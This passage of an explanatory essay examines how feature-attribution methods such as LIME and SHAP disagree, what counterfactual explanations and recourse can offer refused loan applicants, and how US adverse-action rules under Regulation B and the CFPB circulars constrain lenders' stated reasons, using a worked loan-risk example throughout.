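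The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top few features of two explanations: the share that appear in both, the share in the same position, the share with the same sign, and the share that match in both position and sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, using either a standard rank correlation or the share of pairs in the same order. In the loan example, setting features to 0 gives the order A, B, C, while Shapley values computed against an applicant with no problems give C, A, B. The two orders share one of their top two features, but in different positions. They agree on one of the three pairs, and their rank correlation is −0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

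Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and the four gradient methods described above. They used records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, records of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each, a collection of news sentences, and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their records had more features. For the news sentences, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which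 scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, they showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendants and asked which one they would rely on. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time when it was an option, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. A third of their reasons cited a method's theory or publication date rather than the case itself. Nearly another third cited whether the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which shows that it is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

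Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this is 12 of 14 people, so it is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The experiments are better evidence that the methods give different explanations, but they compared the methods with each other and not with the models, so they cannot show which explanations were wrong, if any were.

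Researchers have since tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets developers control how much the explanations disagree, as well as how accurate the model is. A bank that used it could get fewer conflicting explanations of the same decision. But agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can produce the same misleading ranking.

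*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that some instability is unavoidable when features carry nearly the same information. Its computer-checked formal proof shows that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, provided that different models fit the data about equally well. For example, if borrowers with high debts nearly always have many credit cards, one good model may rely on the debts and another, equally accurate, on the cards. When the lender replaces one model with the other, the ranking must either change or misdescribe one of them. Calling the two features tied avoids this problem but leaves the ranking incomplete. This result matters less to the refused applicant than the conflict between methods, because the lender used one particular model to refuse her.

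### Approximations around different cases

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022), which shares two authors with the disagreement study, offered an explanation for that study's findings. It showed that eight popular methods all replace the model with a weighted sum of features that imitates it around one case, as LIME does openly. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered cases on which the imitation has to work, and in the loss, which is how they measure the imitation's errors.

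LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which removes features to see what changes, all switch features on or off and penalise the squared difference between the two outputs, but they weight the combinations of features differently. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features and penalises differences between gradients. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients also matches gradients, but it scales all the features down together towards zero. Gradient × Input is the limiting case of Integrated Gradients, where the scaling barely changes the features. Some well-known methods, such as DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, do not fit this description.

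The analysis explains why, in the earlier experiments, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Even for a model that is a weighted sum, the first pair gives the weights, while the second gives each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Suppose a model adds 2 points for each year of age and 10 for each missed payment. For a 50-year-old with one missed payment, the gradients are 2 for age and 10 for the missed payment, so the missed payment ranks first. Gradient × Input gives 100 for age and 10 for the missed payment, so age ranks first. Some of the measured disagreement therefore came from comparing different quantities.

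Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Explanations of a given form, such as weighted sums, have a smallest achievable worst-case error over all inputs. However well an explanation of that form imitates the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. In the loan example, a weighted sum of A, B and C cannot reproduce the product AB. The smallest worst-case error is 10 points, so every such explanation is wrong by at least 10 points for some applicant. If the model is itself a weighted sum, the minimum is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation's accuracy.

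They tested this on two datasets, including 9,871 applications for home equity credit, by altering the features that each method rated as important or unimportant. Which methods performed best depended largely on how the test altered the features. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added random noise.

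One proposed minimum requirement for choosing a method is that if the model is simple enough for the explanation to copy exactly, the method should recover it. This favours SmoothGrad, the plain gradient or a noise-based variant of LIME when features vary continuously, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion when features are either on or off. The loan features are on or off, but the methods favoured for them can still disagree, giving either 45, 40 and 30 or 25, 20 and 30. Choosing between these methods requires someone to decide which neighbourhood matters.

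### If someone fixes the question first

Perhaps the disagreement is harmless, and people only need to specify what they are asking. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that methods based on Shapley values differ because each builds in a different set of reference cases and treats the choice as a technical detail. It argues that the person who wants the explanation should make that choice deliberately, by asking why the model gave this output rather than the output for some particular case or group. That question determines which reference cases the calculation uses. Han and colleagues similarly argue that once someone specifies a neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one that imitates the model most closely there.

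This removes the conflict between the methods for the comparisons based on van Fraassen's theory. With the neighbour who had low debts as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0, 40 and 0. With the colleague who had missed no payments, they are 45, 0 and 0. In both cases, setting features to their baseline values one at a time gives the same numbers as the Shapley values.

The disagreement disappears because each comparison involves only one difference. Compared with an applicant who has no problems, this applicant differs in three features, two of which interact. The 40 points arise only when a missed payment and high debts occur together, and nothing in the model determines how much of that belongs to each. Shapley's symmetry axiom splits the points equally, which is fair when players are sharing a prize, but the applicant is not sharing anything. A lender could report that the 40 points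 came from the combination, which would be accurate and would not require splitting them.

The choice of baseline determines which question an explanation addresses, but applicants rarely know that a baseline exists, so in practice the lender or its software supplier picks one. Honest developers can pick it out of habit, as the practitioners in the 2022 study did, and dishonest ones can manipulate LIME and SHAP. Disagreement between methods is harmless only if the recipient knows which question the explanation addresses and wanted that question answered.

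### When an attribution cannot answer the question

A method may be unable to answer a question even when the question is clearly stated. People often use attributions to predict what the model would do if a feature changed, for example whether an applicant's risk would fall if she reduced her debts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better at this than guessing.

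The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom. Linearity requires that, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

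Suppose a model uses only one feature, the ratio of debt to income, and gives a risk of 60 to an applicant with a ratio of 41%. Its average over the baseline applicants is 45. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 15. But the risk could be rising or falling with debt around 41%, as long as the rest of the curve brings the average to 45. The attribution is 15 in both cases, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether to reduce her debts or increase them. Linearity lets the researchers extend this example to models with many features.

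The formal result concerns a user who looks only at the attributions and tries to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case. The user's specificity is the rate of correct answers when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the rate when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that:

Specificity ≤ 1 − Sensitivity

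Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around the case, and some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, for each of the two behaviours, the range of possible models includes models that behave that way near the case and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption. The loan model does not meet the assumptions, since its features take only two values and anyone with the formula already knows how it behaves.

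Because a worst-case theorem might have little bearing on the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and used explanation methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to chance.

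The theorem leaves several ways to get a reliable answer. If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. For other models, one can use the gradient for extremely small changes and run the model repeatedly on altered cases for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a noticeable response to a small change in any of ten features at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank can easily do that many runs, but an applicant who has only a letter cannot run the model at all. Shapley values can still be used to divide up a difference from a baseline, but the theorem shows that people should not read them as predictions. One group of medical researchers did so when they took values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a clinical trial's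 results.

### Do local explanations work only for simple models?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues suspect that the difficulty goes beyond particular methods. They conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for all its cases must already be simple. If so, post-hoc methods would fail for the models that people most need help to understand.

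One definition of an informative explanation starts with all the models the lender might be using, given what the applicant knows. When she learns her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one, and when she receives the explanation, she can rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining models are, as a group, less complex than before. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the group can fit labels assigned by coin tosses.

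The definition excludes some explanations that pass other tests. "Your risk was 85 because the model gave you 85" is perfectly faithful, but it rules out nothing. An explanation can also be uninformative even if it rules out some models. If the applicant knows that the lender uses a small decision tree, a gradient of zero rules out only the trees with a dividing line exactly at her position, and the remaining trees could treat other applicants in almost any way.

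Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because such a function can have any gradient at one point and behave quite differently a tiny distance away. They become informative if there are known limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes. Although SHAP draws on a much wider range of cases, it is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. For continuous features, the Shapley values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can match that average and those outputs and still fit any other set of cases. If the tree's depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative, given enough cases.

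These proofs support the conjecture for several popular methods, but they do not establish it for every possible kind of explanation. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that image classifiers with limited curvature, which count as "simple" here, can be highly accurate. Their definition covers only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much.

One could also object that the applicant wants to understand her own refusal, not to reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that all practical methods produce explanations by probing the model on other cases, so an explanation inevitably contains information about those cases, and that nobody can judge a method from one explanation. This is reasonable for assessing methods, but it is a demanding standard for a refusal letter. For a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, SHAP correctly reports how far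 each function raised the applicant's score above its average. If those functions could be arbitrarily complicated, the report still counts as uninformative under the definition, although she may find it a good answer to her question.

The proposed remedy is to supply more than a single set of numbers. A developer could guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly among similar cases, or disclose something about the form of the model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her risk score is 85 and that, compared with an applicant with no problems, her Shapley values are 25 for a missed payment, 20 for high debts and 30 for a short history. Countless models fit those figures. The lender then adds that the score is the sum of a fixed starting value, points for a missed payment, points for a short history, and points for having both a missed payment and high debts. The 20 for her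 debts must be half of the points for the combination, so the combination adds 40. The other half accounts for 20 of the 25 for her missed payment, which leaves 5 for the missed payment alone. Her short history adds 30, and the starting value is the remaining 10. She can recover the whole formula only because it is simple enough for the lender to describe in a sentence.

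## Is it enough to say what would have changed the outcome?

Feature attributions divide a score among the model's inputs, but a refused applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. It is probably the most precisely specified kind of explanation available, because anyone who can run the model can check it by changing the facts as described and seeing whether the decision changes. The standard version comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved her at £45,000.

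### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and adjust the facts of the case, looking for the altered case x′ that solves:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case x′, and y′ is the output she wants. The squared term penalizes missing that output, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two cases. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

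For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes to each feature k, after dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature varies among people in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values for a feature and that feature's median. A £5,000 rise in income therefore counts as a small change where incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

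A target score can work badly when the decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose the lender in the loan example sets the target at 50. Changing only the applicant's credit history gives a risk of 55, and changing only her debts gives 45. Both miss the target by 5, so the squared term treats them as equally good, although the lender would still refuse her at 55. Later researchers often require the decision itself to change. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026), for instance, defines a counterfactual as the nearest case that gets the favourable outcome.

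For the refused applicant, who scored 85, there are three single changes to try:

| Change | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past year | 40 | Approved |
| Debts at or below 40% of income | 45 | Approved |
| Credit history of two years or more | 55 | Refused |

Two answers tie, since either change is enough. A longer credit history is not enough, although credit history led one of the Shapley rankings.

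Wachter and colleagues argue that telling a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the outcome serves three purposes. She learns which facts the refusal depended on, which records to check if she wants to contest it, and what to change before she applies again. Without this information, she might have to check tens of thousands of items the lender holds about her. She doesn't need to understand the model, and the lender doesn't need to reveal how it works. Wachter and colleagues concede that such counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to know how a system works, and that they don't provide the statistics needed to test it for racial bias.

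### Which change is smallest?

Choosing a distance measure breaks the tie between the missed payment and the debts. The suggested formula divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero when more than half of borrowers share the same value, so it fails for many yes-or-no features. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. If 10% of past borrowers missed a payment and 20% had high debts, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so removing the missed payment is a change of 3.3 units and lowering the debts is a change of 2.5. The lender would tell the applicant about her debts because that is the smaller change. If the two percentages were reversed, it would tell her about the missed payment. Neither distance measures how hard the change would be for her.

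Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure can matter. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. They then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the answer was an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6. Scaling each feature by its spread gave a grade average of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1. With their preferred distance, the grade average stayed the same and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

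For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the predictions were independent of race, because a smaller change to other variables may have been enough to produce the desired output.

### What the applicant can change

Recourse is a change a person can make that would reverse the decision. The applicant cannot undo her missed payment, so of the two answers, only lowering her debts relative to her income is recourse.

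Some models leave people with no recourse. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun, Spangher and Liu examined models that add up weighted features. If at least one feature with a nonzero weight can go up or down without limit, everyone has recourse in theory. Otherwise, a single fixed feature can remove it. Suppose people can earn one point for each of several things within their control, and they need all of those points to pass. If a characteristic they cannot change subtracts more than one point, nobody with that characteristic can pass.

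Everyone refused under the loan formula has high debts, so they could all get approved by reducing them. But if the lender added 40 points for ever having been bankrupt, a former bankrupt would score at least 50 whatever they did, and would always be refused. "You would have been approved if you had never gone bankrupt" could be accurate for some of them and might help them dispute the policy, but it is useless as advice because they can't undo the bankruptcy.

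Even when a feature can change, the counterfactual doesn't show how to change it. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore propose looking for the smallest set of actions that would lead to approval, taking into account how each action affects other features. For example, a lender might tell an applicant to earn more. If he finds a better-paid job, his length of employment goes back to zero, and a lender whose model counts both features may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, both features improve, and he may need a smaller raise than the lender mentioned. The invented loan formula is unusual in that paying down high debts always works, whatever the side effects.

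*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. With only a diagram of which features affect which, researchers can still find actions that are likely to succeed. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also point out that a person checking her file for mistakes doesn't need one. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to find errors, since a wrongly recorded payment has no effect on her real debts. It is a much weaker defence of using them as advice, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in income can bring other changes that defeat the purpose.

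### Assumptions about people's lives

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) extends this criticism to the principal reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Counterfactual explanations and lists of principal reasons both disclose a few features and withhold the rest, so both depend on assumptions about the applicant's life that the lender cannot check.

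One assumption is that a feature corresponds to an action. The applicant could bring her debts to 40% of her income or below by paying off a loan, working more hours or changing jobs, and these take different amounts of time. Her risk could also fall just because time passes. If she missed her payment ten months ago, it will drop out of the formula in two months and her risk will fall to 40 without her paying off anything. Waiting may then be the easiest option, unless she needs the money now. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) identifies the neglect of time as a significant limitation of current recourse methods.

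Lenders also assume that they can use their data to compare different changes. One lender might calculate from its records that earning an extra $5,000 is equivalent to spending another year in the same job, while a competitor might put the figure at $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for a particular person, which varies.

Advice about what would change the outcome may also conflict with the applicant's other plans. An applicant who wants to change jobs for better health insurance shouldn't stay in her current job just because a lender rewards long employment. The advice can also cause problems by leaving out features that the model uses. If a letter advises an applicant to earn more and owe less, she may change jobs for a higher salary without knowing that the model also considers how long she has been in her job.

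Someone who goes past the recommended value may end up worse off. For example, the model might rate people who have spent two to four years in a job above those who have spent five. Lenders also set interest rates, so advice on how to get an expensive loan may not help a borrower who would only accept a cheap one.

This gives the lender considerable power, because in the loan example it has to choose between two correct answers. It might mention the debts because the applicant can do something about them, or because it sells debt consolidation loans. To choose well for her, it would have to know about her health, her family and her plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They also worry that explanations which favour easy changes could hide a decision that depended mostly on something like race, and leave people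 believing that they could control the outcome.

They want lenders to at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Their argument about what lenders do not know is convincing but conceptual. It does not establish how often people follow bad advice, and they call for research on what applicants do after receiving an explanation.

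### Will the advice still work next year?

Acting on a counterfactual takes time, and lenders retrain their models. Suppose the applicant spends eight months paying down her debts, which should bring her risk to 45. Meanwhile, the lender refits the formula to newer data, and a short credit history now adds 35 points instead of 30. If nothing else has changed, she scores 50 and the lender refuses her again, although she did what it told her.

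*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that recommendations requiring less effort from people were less likely to remain valid when the model changed. Kostrzewa and Zięba have since measured how often recommendations remain valid. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, including one of applications for home equity credit. They made 200 changed versions of every network, for example by resampling the training data, adding new records, altering the network's size or slightly changing its parameters, and tested the same counterfactuals on all of them.

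On average, counterfactuals produced by the method of Wachter and colleagues remained valid under 52% to 68% of the changes to the networks, depending on the dataset. The home equity data gave the lowest figure. Yet even the most disruptive type of change altered only about 5% of the networks' decisions on ordinary test cases. The counterfactuals were probably more fragile because a search for the smallest change to the input stops just past the cut-off, where a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision.

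Methods designed for durability did much better. RobX, which moves the recommendation towards past cases where the model's favourable output is stable, produced recommendations that survived at least 99.9% of the model changes on every dataset. But on the home equity data, the changes it recommended were more than twice as large as the ordinary method's. Larger changes aren't always necessary. APΔS, which is built to withstand small disturbances to a network's parameters, recommended smaller changes than the ordinary method on the home equity data, and its recommendations survived 94.7% of the model changes. On a breast cancer dataset, the survival rate was only 58.5%. A lender would therefore have to know what kind of model update it is likely to make before it could promise much. The benchmark also ignores how long the recommended changes take and whether people can make them at all, so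 its figures don't measure how often real applicants would succeed.

Durable advice can be unfair as well as demanding. Ganesh and colleagues ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets and found that advice lasts longer when it directs people towards regions where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones. These regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves. They also measured each group's burden as its refusal rate multiplied by the average size of the changes asked of its refused members. In most settings, the gap in burden between groups grew as the advice became more durable.

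The applicants' own efforts can also invalidate the advice. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers lenders that can make only a limited number of loans. Suppose lower scores are better, and a lender has money for 60 loans and 100 applicants, 60 of whom score below the cut-off of 50. If 20 of the other 40 pay down their debts, 80 people score below 50 and the lender has to lower its cut-off. The refused applicant, who has reached 45, could then be refused again even though the scoring formula hasn't changed. Jabbari proposes anticipating the new cut-off and giving people more demanding targets, or advising only some of them to try. In his experiments, targets tailored to each person could make success more likely, but at a higher cost.

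*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) raises the related problem that people who act on recourse change the data from which the lender learns. It advises against both standard counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse, and favours recommendations that improve the actual outcome, not just the model's prediction of it. For a borrower, that means becoming more likely to repay. Such recommendations should be more likely to remain valid as the data change, but they require the lender to know what causes default, which its model was not designed to identify.

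A person's circumstances can change even when the model does not. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam, ignores the advice to attend office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The circumstances that affect the score may still be different on the second attempt. A calculation that holds everything else about the applicant constant leaves out this variation.

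### Several answers and a promise

Defenders of counterfactuals respond to the problem of choosing one answer by giving several. Wachter and colleagues already recommended this. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) turned it into a method called DiCE, which selects a set of altered cases together. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) explains that DiCE minimises how far the outputs are from the desired one, plus the average distance from the real case, minus a score for how much the altered cases differ from each other. Two weights set the balance between these three terms. The refused applicant could then receive both of her answers, check the record of the missed payment and decide whether to pay down her debts or wait.

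Offering a set of counterfactuals answers much of the objection about the lender's power, although someone still has to set the weights and the number of answers. There is also no single definition of a counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types. Some are short and informative but do not exist for every case, while others always exist but can be very numerous.

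The more answers a lender gives, the more it reveals about its model. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will accept this disclosure if outsiders could use it to reconstruct the model. In the loan example, three answers are enough to do so. The lender might tell the applicant that it would have approved her without the missed payment, that it would also have approved her with lower debts, and that a longer credit history would have made no difference. If she assumes that having fewer problems never counts against anyone, she can work out that the lender refuses exactly those people who have both a missed payment and high debts. Each answer would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of features, and Wachter and colleagues think reasonable limits on the number of answers would protect trade secrets.

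One proposed answer to retraining is for the lender to keep its promise even after the model changes. It could judge a returning applicant by the model that refused her, or agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated conditions within a fixed period. This would solve the applicant's problem completely, as long as the lender still has money to lend. But the lender would bear the risk if newer data showed that people in her position often default.

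Ganesh and colleagues propose a compromise. When a lender retrains, it could usually choose among many models that predict about equally well (the Rashomon set), so it might as well choose one that honours its past advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve the applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models would do so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and ten models, the formula gives 99.9%. But it applies to one applicant at a time, and a lender normally uses the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models for all the applicants together kept more of the advice valid without requiring more of the applicants, and choosing from a hundred helped further. The gains were small where nearly all or almost none of the advice would have stayed valid anyway. Sometimes no model kept all of it valid, so the lender would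 have to decide which applicants to let down.

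## What kind of explanation does the law require?

A lender that explains a refusal has to decide whether to explain the score or the decision, which baseline to use and how many reasons to give. Laws in the United States and the European Union restrict some of these choices. An American lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit but doesn't have to explain how they counted against the applicant. In the EU, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this entitles people to an explanation of their own case, until the EU's highest court largely settled the question in 2025.

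### Principal reasons in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. In 1976, Congress strengthened it by requiring lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, explained the purpose of this requirement in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement that it later withdrew. According to the CFPB, lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions, and applicants who learn the reasons can correct a mistake or improve their credit.

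Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Regulation B therefore rules out the answer "Your application did not meet our criteria", which van Fraassen's theory of explanation had no clear way to exclude. The lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it can either include the reasons or tell her how to get them.

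The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these rules, comes close to requiring faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against him, the lender must tell him so and can't substitute a more plausible reason, even though he may not see what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

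However, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". "Length of credit history" would be enough for the refused applicant, because she could probably guess that hers was too short. "Length of employment" would be much less helpful if the model favoured a moderate number of years in a job, because an applicant couldn't tell whether he had stayed too long or not long enough.

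The reasons a lender must disclose also depend on how it reached the decision. If it automatically refuses people because of a particular factor, it must name that factor. So if a lender replaced the loan formula with the equivalent rule of refusing anyone with both a missed payment and high debts, it could no longer cite credit history in its letters. Under the commentary, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after a further review, the reasons must come from both stages.

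She may also receive a second list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit score from a consumer report must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four, in order of their effect on the score. The CFPB noted in Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024) that employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports have similar duties. The list of score factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because what lowered a credit score may not be why the lender refused the loan. Ranking factors by their effect also leaves open how to measure that effect, and attribution methods disagree on this.

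### Two permitted ways to choose the reasons

The commentary does not require any particular method for selecting the principal reasons from a credit score, but it describes two acceptable ones. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum for approval, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

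These averages are baselines, although the commentary doesn't use that word. If a model adds separate points for each feature, comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants gives the same numbers as the marginal version of SHAP. Comparing her with the average of people who barely qualified gives the SHAP values with that group as the baseline.

In the loan formula, more points mean more risk, so the lender would look for the factors on which the applicant is furthest above the average. The approved applicants closest to the cut-off all have a risk of 45. They have a missed payment and a short credit history but low debts, like the neighbour in the earlier example. Suppose that, of all applicants, 10% have missed a payment, 2% have both a missed payment and high debts, and half have short credit histories.

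| | Missed payment by itself | Missed payment together with high debts | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant's points | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Average for applicants with a risk of 45 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Her points above that average | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Average for all applicants | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Her points above that average | 4.5 | 39.2 | 15 |

Credit history is the second-largest factor when the lender compares her with all applicants, but it is not a factor when the comparison is with those who barely qualified. The lender could therefore send a letter that mentions her credit history or one that doesn't, and cite the commentary to defend either.

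The comparison with people who barely qualified causes another difficulty. Everyone in that group has missed a payment, so only her debts set the applicant apart, and a letter based on this method would name nothing else. Yet the lender would have approved her without the missed payment, so it seems to be a principal reason too, and the commentary forbids leaving out principal reasons. If the group also included applicants with a risk of 40, none of whom has missed a payment, the letter would name the missed payment as well. Whether the letter names it may therefore depend on how the lender interprets "slightly above".

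Both methods also assume that every factor has its own points. That is true of a traditional scorecard but not of the loan formula, where 40 points belong to the combination of the missed payment and the debts. A lender comparing her with all applicants could count all 40 towards the missed payment, which would then be 43.7 points above average. Her debts would contribute nothing and drop out of the letter. Or the lender could count the 40 points towards her debts, leaving the missed payment with only 4.5. The commentary gives no guidance on whether the lender may name the combination as a single reason. The problem is much worse for machine-learning models, which may contain many such combinations.

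The law also doesn't set a fixed number of reasons. The commentary says only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. That is sensible for readers, but in a model with hundreds of features, the four that contribute most may account for only a small part of the score.

### The sample checklist and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample letters for lenders, some of which include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the checklist has 23 reasons, and many lenders whose models use newer kinds of data have been ticking whichever come closest. This was already against the rules, because the official commentary on the appendix states that a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" if that was not the factor it actually used. The lender should instead change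 the form or write in the real reason.

The bureau issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders could not use a model if they could not give specific and accurate reasons for decisions made with it, and that the model's complexity was no excuse. In a note to the circular, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Lenders would still have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

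In September 2023 the bureau released Circular 2023-03, which concerned the checklist. If an applicant was refused because a model counted his profession against him, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed the profession predicted his income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

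The bureau argued that specificity matters more when the link between a factor and repayment is not obvious, because the lender doesn't have to explain the link. This is a reasonable way to make a limited duty more useful. An applicant whose letter names his profession as the reason can at least ask why the lender considers it risky. If the letter gave the reason as "insufficient projected income", he would look for a mistake in his salary details.

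On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back its enforcement and saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding guidance. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would keep reviewing the documents, but would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime.

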